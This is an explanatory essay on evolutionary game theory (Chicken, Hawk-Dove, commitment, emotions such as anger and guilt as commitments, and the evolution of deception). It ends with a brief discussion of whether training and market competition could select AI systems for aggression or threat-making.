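# Does Competition Select for Reckless and Threat-Making Agents? Evolutionary Models, Emotions as Commitments, and AI

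## Selection, preferences and commitment

Chicken is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes a confrontation that one side can win only if the other gives way, and that ruins both if neither does. Two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. In a common scoring, if only one swerves, the driver who goes straight wins and gets +1, while the other loses face and gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −1,000. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the Cold War policy of brinkmanship to this game. Biologists study the same structure, which they call Hawk-Dove, as a model of animals contesting food or territory.

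A driver does best to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve otherwise. With the numbers above, swerving is the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver will go straight exceeds one in a thousand, so even a slight doubt about the other driver's sanity is enough to make a careful driver yield. This makes a reputation for recklessness valuable, which raises the question of whether competition makes reckless agents more common.

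### Winning by losing an option

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who visibly gives up the ability to steer. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes the passage. The "skillful" player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is at full speed. The other driver must then either swerve, for a payoff of −1, or crash, for −1,000. Kahn added that the rival must be watching and must not be throwing out a wheel too. In an extract that the Hudson Institute reproduces, he called this class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality".

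The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the logic a decade earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He was interested in bargains where more for one side means less for the other, as when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. In such cases, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that the buyer would pay more rather than lose it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, who will collect $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer no longer has to bluff about refusing to go higher, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

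This is a commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that changes what others do. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes this as turning a one-stage game into a two-stage game, in which the committed player has already moved and the other can only respond. A commitment works only if the other side can see the restriction and the player cannot undo it. Schelling noticed that the second condition can easily fail even in the house example, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

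Anybody might use a bet, but a person's character can serve the same purpose. In the *Essay*, a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) added a careless attitude toward injury, a cultivated inability to understand what others are threatening, and a reputation for losing self-control. All of these can be advantages in a conflict. They can also protect the weaker side. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people for buying off pirates who raided its coast, which makes more sense given that there is little point in threatening people who cannot pay.

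Fessler and Quintelier's *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* distinguishes objective commitment, where backing out brings costs from outside, from subjective commitment, where the agent values the course of action more than the alternatives and would feel bad about abandoning it. The driver without a steering wheel has an objective commitment. A driver who would rather die than swerve has a subjective one, and only this driver would still have the commitment on the next road. Fessler and Quintelier argue that objective commitments are more reliable signals, which is a difficulty for any theory that temperament can commit a driver as a missing steering wheel does. Scholars such as Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer did suggest that some emotions might serve as commitments, though Reed and DeScioli's *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017) recounts that this took decades.

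When both sides commit themselves, both can lose. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a signed offer is absolutely binding. Each signs before the other's letter arrives, the offers don't match, and there is no sale even though both wanted one. The equivalent in Chicken is two drivers without steering wheels, who crash and lose 1,000 each, the worst result in the game. A driver who never swerves gains 1 against every cautious driver but suffers this loss against another who never swerves, so the average payoff from never swerving depends on how many others do the same.

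### Which strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory deals with this kind of dependence. Its basic quantity is the material payoff, or fitness, which is what an agent gains in resources or offspring. Fitness determines whether the agent's type spreads, whatever the agent wants. Alger (2022) notes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that when a trait is passed on by culture, fitness counts cultural descendants instead of biological ones.

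According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), in 1972. He wanted to explain why animals of the same species usually fight without seriously injuring each other. Many biologists explained this restraint as behaviour for the good of the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that limited fighting benefits the individual animal as well.

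An ESS is a strategy that, once common, cannot be displaced by a small number of agents using another one. To state this exactly, write w(x, y) for the material payoff of an agent that uses strategy x against an agent that uses y, and suppose that agents from a very large population meet in random pairs. Strategy x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, one of two conditions holds:

- w(x, x) > w(y, x): against the common strategy, x earns more than the newcomer does; or
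- w(x, x) = w(y, x) and w(x, y) > w(y, y): the two do equally well against the common strategy, but x does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

The order of the conditions comes from how often each kind of meeting happens. While newcomers are rare, nearly everyone's opponent uses x, so payoffs against other newcomers matter only when payoffs against x are tied.

In Chicken, neither "always swerve" nor "always go straight" passes the test, because each can invade a population of the other. Where everyone swerves, drivers earn 0, and a lone driver who goes straight earns 1. Where everyone goes straight, drivers lose 1,000, and a lone driver who swerves loses only 1.

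To see where the population ends up, one needs a rule for how shares change over time. The usual one is the replicator dynamics, which the online text *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits to Taylor and Jonker in 1978:

dx/dt = x · (f − F)

Here x is a type's share of the population, f is that type's average material payoff and F is the average payoff over everybody. If a type earns more than average, its share grows at a rate proportional to the gap times its current share. If a share x of drivers always go straight and the rest always swerve, the numbers above give dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 1,000x). The share of straight drivers therefore rises when it is below one in a thousand and falls when it is above. If the loss from a crash were only 10, the share would settle at one in ten.

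At that balance, both types earn −0.001 per encounter when a crash has a payoff of −1,000, slightly less than the 0 that everyone would get if all drivers swerved. A few reckless drivers persist even though this leaves everyone worse off, including them, because the replicator dynamics makes each type more or less common according to its own payoff, not according to what is best for the population.

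### When preferences spread instead of actions

The drivers in that calculation follow a fixed rule and never look at who is coming. Schelling's bargainers do look, and so do most of the agents that matter here. The indirect evolutionary approach is a way to model them. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, credit it to Güth and Yaari in 1992. It separates the material payoff from an agent's subjective preferences, meaning what the agent acts to achieve, and it runs as a loop:

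1. Each agent chooses the action that best serves its own preferences, given what it knows or expects about its opponent.
2. The agents' choices together produce material payoffs.
3. Preferences whose holders earned higher material payoffs become more common, and the agents of the next round start again at step 1.

Huck and Oechssler use a small bargaining game that clearly separates what players want from what they earn. A proposer divides a resource of size 2, either equally or by keeping almost all of it. The responder can accept the offer or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. Some responders care only about what they receive, so they accept the small offer. Others get enough satisfaction from revenge to refuse it. That satisfaction affects their choice in step 1 but is not counted in step 2, where a refusal is worth zero.

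Suppose the scrap is 0.1. If proposers offer it to everyone, a vengeful responder refuses and earns 0 while an ordinary one accepts and earns 0.1, so vengefulness declines. If proposers can tell who is vengeful, they offer that responder an equal share, and the vengeful type earns 1 without having to refuse anything. Whether a preference spreads can therefore depend on what opponents know. Güth and Yaari assumed that players recognise each other's preferences. Huck and Oechssler doubted that this is usually possible, because every responder would gain by pretending to be vengeful. Visible preferences are those that opponents can observe before they act, whether perfectly or only with some probability. A responsive agent observes or predicts its opponent's disposition and chooses its best reply.

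Huck and Oechssler call the difference between preferences and fixed strategies one of degree, since a fixed rule could in principle list a reply for every situation. Still, preferences allow an exact definition of recklessness. A reckless type treats conflict or an accident as less harmful than it materially is. Suppose a driver feels a crash as −10 when its material payoff is −1,000. An ordinary driver swerves once the chance of meeting a driver who goes straight passes one in a thousand, but this driver keeps going until the chance passes one in ten. A responsive opponent who knows this will yield, but an equally reckless one may not, and then both lose the full 1,000.

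### Four dispositions that look alike

A driver who does not swerve may enjoy taking risks, take whatever others will not defend, have sworn never to back down, or want to see the other car wrecked. These are different traits that are advantageous in different circumstances, though people tend to call them all recklessness.

| Disposition | What it is | How it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Willingness to accept a chance of serious loss for a chance of gain | When one winner takes the whole prize, a long shot can beat a safe course that never comes first |
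| Aggression | Readiness to escalate a contest instead of yielding | Every rival that backs off leaves the prize behind |
| Commitment to threats | Being bound to carry out a threat if others do not comply | Rivals who believe the threat concede, so the agent seldom has to carry it out |
| Spite | A preference for lowering another agent's payoff, even at some cost to oneself | Where success depends on rank, a rival's loss can be worth more than one's own |

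One way to tell them apart is to change the situation and see which behaviour remains. If there is no rival, only a choice between a safe sum and a lottery, an agent can still show risk tolerance but not the other three. If there is a rival who cannot see the agent's disposition until the contest has begun, commitment does not help, because nobody can yield to a threat they do not know about. An aggressive agent still beats timid ones in that case. If the rival gives in at once, an agent that only wanted the prize or the concession has no reason to go further, but a spiteful one may still accept a loss to harm the rival.

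The distinction between commitment and spite is the hardest to draw in practice. When an agent carries out a failed threat, it accepts a loss to hurt someone, which looks just like spite. The vengeful responder who rejects a tiny offer does the same. The difference is that this responder wants to harm someone only after an unfair offer, while a purely spiteful agent needs no provocation.

### What competition could select in AI

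For AI, the question is whether the processes that produce and spread AI systems make any of these four dispositions more common. Selection might act on three things, each with its own version of the material payoff.

Selection can act on a model's behaviour during training. Developers run the model on tasks, score what it does, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is the payoff, so a disposition spreads if it raises the score, whether or not anyone intended to encourage it.

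Selection also acts on AI products in the market. Companies and individuals choose which systems to use, and widely used systems run in more copies and influence later systems. The payoff here is adoption, so a negotiating agent that never backs down might lose points in training but still attract customers, or score well in training but fail to attract them.

Developers also compete for investment, customers and skilled staff, and a firm that loses enough of these drops out. A developer can be reckless in testing and releasing a cautious system, and a careful developer can build an aggressive one. A finding about the temperament of models therefore doesn't by itself establish the temperament of the companies that make them.

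## Aggression in Hawk-Dove contests

In a Hawk-Dove contest, each animal can escalate, fighting until it wins or is injured, or display, making a show of strength and leaving if the other escalates. Maynard Smith and Price simulated such contests with five fairly elaborate strategies. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reduced the game to two strategies, hawks that always escalate and doves that always display.

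The prize adds V to fitness, and a serious injury reduces fitness by C. When two hawks meet, they fight, and each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each gains (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize, and the loser leaves unharmed. The numbers in brackets are for V = 40 and C = 100.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
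|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 (−30) | V (40) |
| Dove | 0 (0) | V/2 (20) |

Adding 1 to every payoff in Chicken changes nobody's best choice and turns it into Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 2,000.

### The stable share of hawks

If a share h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

- Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V
- Dove: (1 − h)V/2

The hawk's payoff minus the dove's is (V − hC)/2, so hawks earn more than doves when h is below V/C and less when it is above. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) note in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* that, under the replicator dynamics, every population that starts with both types ends up at h = V/C.

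With V = 40 and C = 100, 40% of the population are hawks at equilibrium. Doves then earn 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average, and hawks earn 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40, which is also 12. If everyone were a dove, everyone would earn 20. The difference of 8 comes from fighting, since 16% of meetings are between two hawks and each of those fights reduces the pair's combined payoff by 100, or 50 each on average.

Deadlier weapons make this population better off. If C increases to 400, the hawk share drops to 10% and the average payoff rises to 18, because the frequency of fights falls faster than the harm per fight rises.

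Lowering C below V has a much worse effect. With C = 30, a hawk that meets another hawk expects 5, which beats the 0 it would get by retreating. Escalating is now better against both hawks and doves, so hawks take over and everyone earns 5, although in a population of doves everyone would still earn 20. Maynard Smith and Price describe a natural case in which each male of a species fights only once in its life and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. Retreating is then as bad as a serious injury, because a male that retreats has no later chance to reproduce.

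### Reckless individuals or occasional recklessness

The formula gives the overall rate of escalation, but not how it is divided among animals. If the rate is 40%, each animal might escalate in 40% of its contests, or 40% of the animals might always escalate while the rest never do. Maynard Smith pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) that a stable population could take either form. The difference matters because only the second form contains reckless individuals for others to recognise.

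The replicator dynamics assumes an infinite population and favours neither animals that mix nor a combination of pure Hawks and pure Doves. In a finite population, chance also changes the share of each type. An older argument was that in a large population these chance changes would almost certainly favour mixers. It was right that mixers earn slightly more than the average whenever chance pushes the overall rate of escalation away from V/C.

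Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (July 2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, calculated the size of this advantage when C = 2V. If hawks, doves and mixers start in equal numbers, their formula gives the mixers about a 51% chance of taking over, compared with 33% if luck alone decided the outcome. If the mixers don't take over, they die out and leave a population of hawks and doves. Making the population larger does not bring the mixers' chance closer to 100%.

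Mixing has somewhat more of an advantage when new mutations arise. A lone mixer has a small chance of taking over a population of hawks and doves, whereas hawks and doves have almost no chance of displacing established mixers. But Nunn and colleagues also looked at animals that can escalate with any probability. In that case, once one group escalates more often than V/C and another less often, the two can coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Fixed temperaments are therefore plausible, though the theory does not guarantee them.

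### When recklessness becomes a commitment

Now suppose that animals choose according to their preferences instead of following a fixed rule. Injury still reduces the material payoff by 100, but one agent feels it as a loss of only 30. To this agent, fighting a hawk is worth 5 and retreating is worth 0. Against a dove, taking the prize is worth 40 and sharing it is worth 20. So the agent escalates whatever its opponent does, even though each fight with a hawk has a material payoff of −30.

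The driver who feels a crash as −10 is less extreme, and still swerves if the other is likely enough to go straight. An agent becomes impossible to deter once the cost it feels drops below V. Its preferences then commit it to going straight, just as removing the steering wheel would, and an opponent that understands them can only choose between yielding for 0 and fighting for −30.

As with the vengeful responders, whether recklessness benefits an agent depends on whether its opponents can recognise it. A lone reckless agent meets ordinary agents who escalate 40% of the time. If they cannot tell that it is reckless, it earns 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12, the same as they earn from each other. If they can tell, they always yield and it earns 40, a gain of 28.

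Maynard Smith and Price noted that the best reply to a hawk is immediate retreat, so ordinary animals benefit from judging whether an opponent is reckless, and others then benefit from feigning uncontrollable rage. If most animals are feigning, those that call the bluff do better. They suggested that an animal might therefore gain from being maniacal in a way that others cannot fake. They offered musth as a possible example, a periodic state in adult male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face from glands near the temples. Other elephants avoid a male in musth, and after it ends he may keep some of the dominance he gained.

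### Responsive agents can increase aggression

We can test whether recognising hawks reduces fighting by adding responsive agents, which see each opponent's type, yield to hawks and take the prize from doves. With V = 40 and C = 100, a responsive agent earns 0 against a hawk, the same as a dove does, and 40 against a dove, whereas a dove earns 20 against another dove. A dove earns 0 against a responsive agent. Doves therefore do worse overall than responsive agents and die out, which leaves a share h of hawks and a share 1 − h of responsive agents.

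A hawk now earns −30 against another hawk and 40 against a responsive agent, or 40 − 70h on average. A responsive agent earns nothing against hawks, so its average is m(1 − h), where m is what responsive agents earn against each other.

Suppose first that responsive agents play the mixed equilibrium among themselves, escalating 40% of the time, so that m = 12. The two types do equally well when

40 − 70h = 12(1 − h), which gives h = 28/58, or 48.3%.

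Each type then earns 12 × 0.517 = 6.2, about half of what hawks and doves earned in the original game. Fights break out in 28% of meetings, up from 16%. In general, the hawk share is V(V + C)/(V² + C²), which is larger than V/C whenever C is larger than V.

If responsive agents instead split the prize evenly with each other, m = 20 and the condition becomes

40 − 70h = 20(1 − h), which gives h = 20/50, or 40%.

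The average payoff is 12 again. Responsive agents have in effect become doves, since they yield to hawks and share with each other.

Comparing the two cases shows why flexibility can increase aggression. A responsive agent that sees a hawk coming backs down, which spares both of them injury and gives the hawk the prize. Hawks therefore exploit responsive agents as easily as they exploited doves. Once the doves are gone, responsive agents can no longer take from them, and if they also fight each other, they do worse than the doves did. Hawks then spread until they meet each other often enough to lose their advantage. Banerjee and Weibull's *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players* (1993) reports a compatible result, that inefficient outcomes can still be weakly stable in a general model where players react to each other's visible types.

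Real animals seldom know a rival's type, but they may have watched its last contest. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) extends an earlier model of "eavesdroppers", which yield to an opponent that won its previous contest and escalate against one that lost. For unrelated animals with V = 40 and C = 100, the paper's equations give 40% hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% doves. Half of all opponents lost their previous contest, so eavesdroppers escalate half of the time, and the rate of escalation rises from 40% to 63%. About a third of meetings turn into fights, and the average payoff falls to 3.7. Winning is now worth more than the prize, because it also makes an eavesdropper yield if the winner meets one in its next contest. The model assumes that all animals fight equally well, so a past victory is not evidence of strength.

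### Strength and ownership

When rivals differ in strength, judging the difference greatly reduces fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a population with equal numbers of large and small animals, in which the large always beat the small and one in three judgements of relative size is wrong. The stable rule is to escalate against an opponent that looks smaller and display to one that looks larger. This rule is stable both when the harm from an injury is a quarter of the prize's value and when it is 17 times the prize's value. With V = 40 and C = 100, animals escalate against an apparent equal only 4% of the time, and about 2% of meetings lead to fights. In this model, a small animal also can't use recklessness to make a large one yield if the large one has judged their sizes correctly, because the large one is certain to win.

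Animals can exaggerate their size, for instance with a mane, and Maynard Smith and Parker found that such bluffs spread if opponents cannot detect them. If animals can evolve the ability to detect bluffs, most populations should end up responding to real strength. Exceptions are more likely in species that can injure each other seriously, because an animal that mistakes an opponent that really is large for a bluffer risks serious injury.

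A difference unrelated to strength can also settle a contest. Maynard Smith observed that rational contestants would toss a coin and let the loser leave, and that arriving first can serve as the coin toss. In the resulting strategy, which biologists call Bourgeois, an animal escalates when it is the owner and retreats when it is the intruder. In a University of Maryland teaching slide with V = 40 and C = 100, Bourgeois animals earn 20 against each other. A dove among them earns 10, and a hawk earns 5 because it takes the prize as owner but has to fight as intruder. The reverse convention, in which owners leave and intruders take over, is equally stable in theory.

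Maynard Smith's best example is Kummer's experiment on hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, the second male avoided a conflict and the first kept the female. Kummer repeated the experiment with another female and the males' roles reversed. The first arrival again kept the female, so a difference in strength between the males cannot explain both results.

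People also respond to roles. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played Hawk-Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Players drawn from a single pool came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters divided the same people into two populations and matched each person with someone from the other population, play moved towards one population playing hawk and the other playing dove, which avoids fights but gives one side nearly everything.

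A convention of this kind would let responsive agents divide prizes among themselves without fighting, which is the case where m = 20. Hawks still made up 40% of that population, but they cannot enter a Bourgeois population, because a Bourgeois owner stands its ground against a hawk while a responsive agent gives way.

### Retaliation

Standing one's ground was also the main finding of the 1973 simulation. Maynard Smith and Price gave their animals harmless tactics and dangerous ones, with a 10% chance that any dangerous move would seriously injure the opponent. A win was worth 60, a serious injury cost 100, and there were small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. The payoffs against two of the opponents are enough to show the pattern:

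| Strategy | Behaviour | Payoff against retaliators | Payoff against hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Never attacks, flees if attacked | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| Hawk | Always attacks | −18.1 | −19.5 |
| Bully | Attacks, but backs down if the opponent persists | 11.9 | 4.9 |
| Retaliator | Harmless unless attacked, then attacks back | 29.0 | −22.3 |
| Prober-Retaliator | Like Retaliator, but occasionally tries an attack and continues if it meets no resistance | 26.9 | −20.1 |

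In a population of retaliators, no strategy does better than retaliating, and hawks do worst. This result holds under moderate changes to the model's numbers, but fails if a single dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury, because striking first then wins most fights before the victim can retaliate.

However, mice, which never fight back, do exactly as well as retaliators when nobody attacks, so selection doesn't keep them out. Once mice exceed 7% of the population, testing every opponent becomes worthwhile, and prober-retaliators, which take advantage of mice, replace retaliators as the main type.

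The outcome also depends on the population's starting mix. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome in the same game in 1975, a mixture of hawks and bullies. With the simulation's payoffs, this mixture is about 58% hawks, and its members average 20 per contest, compared with 29 among retaliators. A population that starts at this mixture cannot easily leave it, because a lone retaliator would earn only about 11.

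In the last column of the table, a retaliator that meets a hawk fights back and averages −22.3, although it would have averaged 19.5 by running away at once. Retaliators can bear this loss when hawks are rare, and hawks stay rare because retaliators fight back even at a loss. An agent that chose its best reply in each encounter would run from a hawk, and hawks that knew this would have no reason to hold back.

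## Anger and vengefulness as commitments

People do fight back at a loss, usually because they are angry. In 1987 the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank each proposed that such emotions can be an advantage. The title of Hirshleifer's paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, sums up the idea. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank modelled tastes that bind people to actions they will later find unattractive. He developed the argument in his 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*.

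The argument is that after a theft, taking revenge would leave the victim worse off and would not undo the loss. A calculating victim therefore lets the matter go, and a thief who expects this can ignore any threat the victim made beforehand. An angry victim wants revenge enough to take it anyway. A thief who expects that will rob somebody else, so the angry person suffers fewer thefts and seldom has to take revenge.

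A calculating person might also take revenge, to build a reputation that deters later thieves. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, reports Frank's answer that people give a lot of weight to the present. Because revenge is a burden now and the benefits of a reputation come later, calculation alone would too often leave thieves unpunished, and anger corrects for this. Collins thinks Frank undervalues calculation, since people do adjust their behaviour to the chance of getting caught.

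### When vengefulness pays

Suppose a thief can take something worth 10 to both the thief and the victim. If the victim takes revenge, the victim loses another 15 and the thief loses 30. Calm people never take revenge and vengeful people always do. Thieves recognise a vengeful person with probability p, and never mistake a calm person for a vengeful one. They don't rob anyone they recognise as vengeful, because they would gain 10 and then lose 30. Vengeful people are rare at first, so thieves rob everyone they don't recognise as vengeful.

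A calm person loses 10 per encounter. A vengeful person loses nothing if the thief recognises them and 25 if not, which averages 25(1 − p). Vengefulness therefore pays when

25(1 − p) < 10, which gives p > 60%.

In general, the recognition rate must exceed the cost of revenge divided by the sum of that cost and the value of the theft. If revenge cost 5 instead of 15, a rate just over one in three would be enough. Once revenge is harmful enough to deter the thief, making it more harmful does not lower the required rate, because the formula does not include the harm to the thief.

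*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) found a similar condition for an agent that answers friendly and unfriendly acts in kind. The agent loses to rational players unless it is likely enough to detect when an opponent is selfish. In the theft example, by contrast, the opponent has to detect the agent's emotional disposition.

Like any commitment, vengefulness deters only those who see it before they act. It also fails if many thieves are too drunk or desperate to care. If thieves recognize vengefulness 80% of the time, it is no longer advantageous once more than a quarter of them steal regardless, because vengeful people then have to take revenge too often.

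Now suppose the recognition rate is 80%, 5% of thieves steal regardless, and vengeful people become common. The other thieves lose on average by robbing someone who shows no sign of vengefulness once more than a third of such people are vengeful, which happens when vengeful people make up about 71% of the population. Above that share, only the 5% still steal. Calm people are then protected too, and they do better than vengeful people because they avoid the losses that come with taking revenge. Below 71%, vengeful people lose 6 per encounter and calm people lose 10.

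The population therefore settles at about 71% vengeful. Deterrable thieves rob about 16% of the people they do not recognise as vengeful, and vengeful and calm people both lose 2 per encounter, compared with 10 if everyone were calm. Vengefulness has a downside for those who have it, but it also protects calm people, whereas reckless drivers in Chicken made everyone worse off, including themselves.

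### Errors and the problem of starting

In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) obtained a similar mixture in a model where observers make mistakes in both directions. The first player can stay out, which leaves both players with 0, or trust the second player. If the second player cooperates, each gets 1. If the second player takes advantage, that player gets 2 and the first loses 1, but the first can then take revenge at a further loss.

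In their numerical example, a vengeful first player gives up 2 to inflict a harm of 4, which turns the second player's gain of 2 into a loss of 2. Second players misread the first player's temperament 10% of the time, and each player does the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time.

| Share of first players who are vengeful | What players try to do | Vengeful player earns | Calm player earns |
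|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Nobody trusts | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Vengeful players trust and calm ones stay out; second players cooperate with those who seem vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| Above 75% | Everyone trusts and cooperates | 0.760 | 0.855 |

When the vengeful share is between 0.2% and 3.6%, either of the first two patterns can occur. Above 75%, calm players do better because punishing accidental betrayals still lowers vengeful players' payoffs. With these numbers, the two types can do equally well only when the vengeful share is 75%.

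Friedman and Singh also let the strength of vengefulness evolve. An intermediate level survives, because weaker vengefulness fails to deter and stronger vengefulness does the avenger more harm than it prevents. That level is lower when people's tempers are easier to read.

However, a population with no vengeful players and almost no trust is also an equilibrium, whatever the error rates. When vengeful people are very rare, most people who look vengeful are calm people whom others have misread, so second players ignore the signs. A slight taste for revenge does not help, because it is too weak to deter anyone. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, looked for a solution in the norms of small groups. There, even weak vengefulness can add to the deterrence that comes from meeting the same people again, and it could grow until it is also an advantage among strangers.

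### Guilt works the same way

The same game can show why a conscience might spread. Suppose some second players would feel too guilty to cheat, and first players trust only those they recognise as honest. An honest player recognised 10% of the time earns 0.1 on average, while a cheat, whom nobody trusts, earns nothing.

Honesty is therefore advantageous here at any recognition rate above zero, whereas vengefulness in the theft example needed a rate above 60%. The thresholds differ because an unrecognised honest person only misses a deal, while an unrecognised vengeful person suffers a theft and then loses more by taking revenge. Like vengefulness, honesty has trouble becoming established, because while honest people are rare, if observers often mistake cheats for honest people, most of those who look honest will be cheats.

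Frank gave the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need trust, being known to blush is a great advantage. He did not expect everyone to become honest. As Collins explains, if everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check, and cheats thrive. In the game above, trusted cheats earn 2 while honest players earn 1. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people take great trouble to find each other and gain from trading, so both types persist.

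The mechanism that makes threats credible also makes promises credible, so selection for visible commitments does not by itself favour threatening agents. Hirshleifer distinguished passions, which respond to what others do, from affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, but unconditional kindness can fail to do so. In Hirshleifer's example, King Lear's generosity to his daughters does not make them cooperate.

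### Mimics

In the theft example, a calm person who can look vengeful does better than someone who really is vengeful. With a recognition rate of 80%, and leaving out thieves who can't be deterred, a vengeful person loses 5 per encounter and an openly calm one loses 10. A calm person who shows the same signs as a vengeful one loses only 2, because thieves rob both equally often but the calm person avoids the further losses that come from taking revenge.

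A signal can survive a lot of mimicry. The thief risks 30 to gain 10, so the signs deter theft as long as more than one in three of the people who show them are vengeful. The severity of revenge does matter here, because if the thief risked 90, more than one in nine would be enough. But mimics do better than vengeful people as long as the signs work, so they keep spreading until thieves ignore the signs. Vengeful people then lose 25 in every encounter.

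Frank's answer, in Collins's summary, is that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, people would stop relying on emotional signs, and faking them would bring no benefit. This explains why the signals we still rely on should be hard to fake, but it does not establish that they are. Collins notes that many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. He suggests that fakers may fail because people eventually find them out, in which case reputation would explain much of what Frank credits to emotion. People also respond to signals that are plainly easy to fake. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, observe that people known to have broken trust often use promises and apologies effectively.

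Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that resembles the toxic Monarch, and consider it unsolved for large populations without group structure. The economists Robson and Samuelson made a more general criticism in 2011. They argued that signals such as tightened lips or flashing eyes are themselves products of evolution, so a theory has to explain how preferences, signals and reactions to signals evolve together, rather than assume that the signals reveal what a person feels.

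*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) took a first step towards such a theory. Each agent in the model has preferences and a level of cognitive skill. Skill itself lowers fitness, but a more skilled agent has some chance of deceiving a less skilled opponent. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Without deception, the agents see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

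One of their applications is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation can be stable if

gain from defecting on a cooperator ≤ cost of skill ÷ chance that it deceives.

Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the cost of a level of skill divided by the probability that it deceives an ordinary agent, and take the lowest value over all levels. Suppose defecting on a cooperator gains 1 and the only useful level of skill costs 0.4. If that skill deceives ordinary agents half of the time, its effective cost is 0.8, which is less than the gain, so deceivers can invade. If it works only a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.6 and they cannot.

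In the stable population that Heller and Mohlin construct, agents have no skill at deception, cooperate with cooperators, and prefer to punish anyone else. Open defectors cannot invade because the agents are visibly ready to punish them, and deceivers cannot because skill at deception reduces fitness.

If deception lowers an agent's payoff by less than defecting raises it, no population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would instead cycle endlessly. Almost everyone would start out naive and cooperative. Deceivers would then spread, leaving a mix of agents with different levels of skill at deception who no longer cooperate, until naive cooperators took over again.

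The stability of cooperation depends heavily on the assumption that agents who are not deceived see each other perfectly. If there is any chance that they misperceive each other, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer stable, even if deception carries an extremely large penalty. Friedman and Singh's mixture allows for misperception, but their definition of equilibrium only requires that no other type could do better. They leave open whether a disturbed population would return to the mixture, although their simulations suggest that nearby populations approach it when averaged over time.

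The result for Hawk-Dove is different when agents' preferences can depend on their opponent's type. Heller and Mohlin find stable populations in which each type cooperates only with itself and more skilled types exploit less skilled ones. The exploiters do not take over, because their skill lowers their fitness by as much as exploitation raises it.

### Does an emotion override a choice?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account. Frank holds that emotions keep people to their threats and promises reliably enough to support cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ross and Dumouchel argue that this commits him to a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can refrain from the action that would serve it best. They endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism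 that such games make no consistent mathematical sense.

An emotion that stops people from doing what they prefer is hard to model in game theory, because payoffs normally represent everything a player cares about. If guilt makes a player prefer to cooperate, that player is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where by definition both players prefer to defect. If guilt leaves the player's preferences unchanged, the player defects.

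Ross and Dumouchel still think Frank identified something real. On their view, emotions are social signals whose meaning comes from cultural conventions rather than from people's inner states. These signals help people settle which game they are playing. Emotions can work as commitments in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

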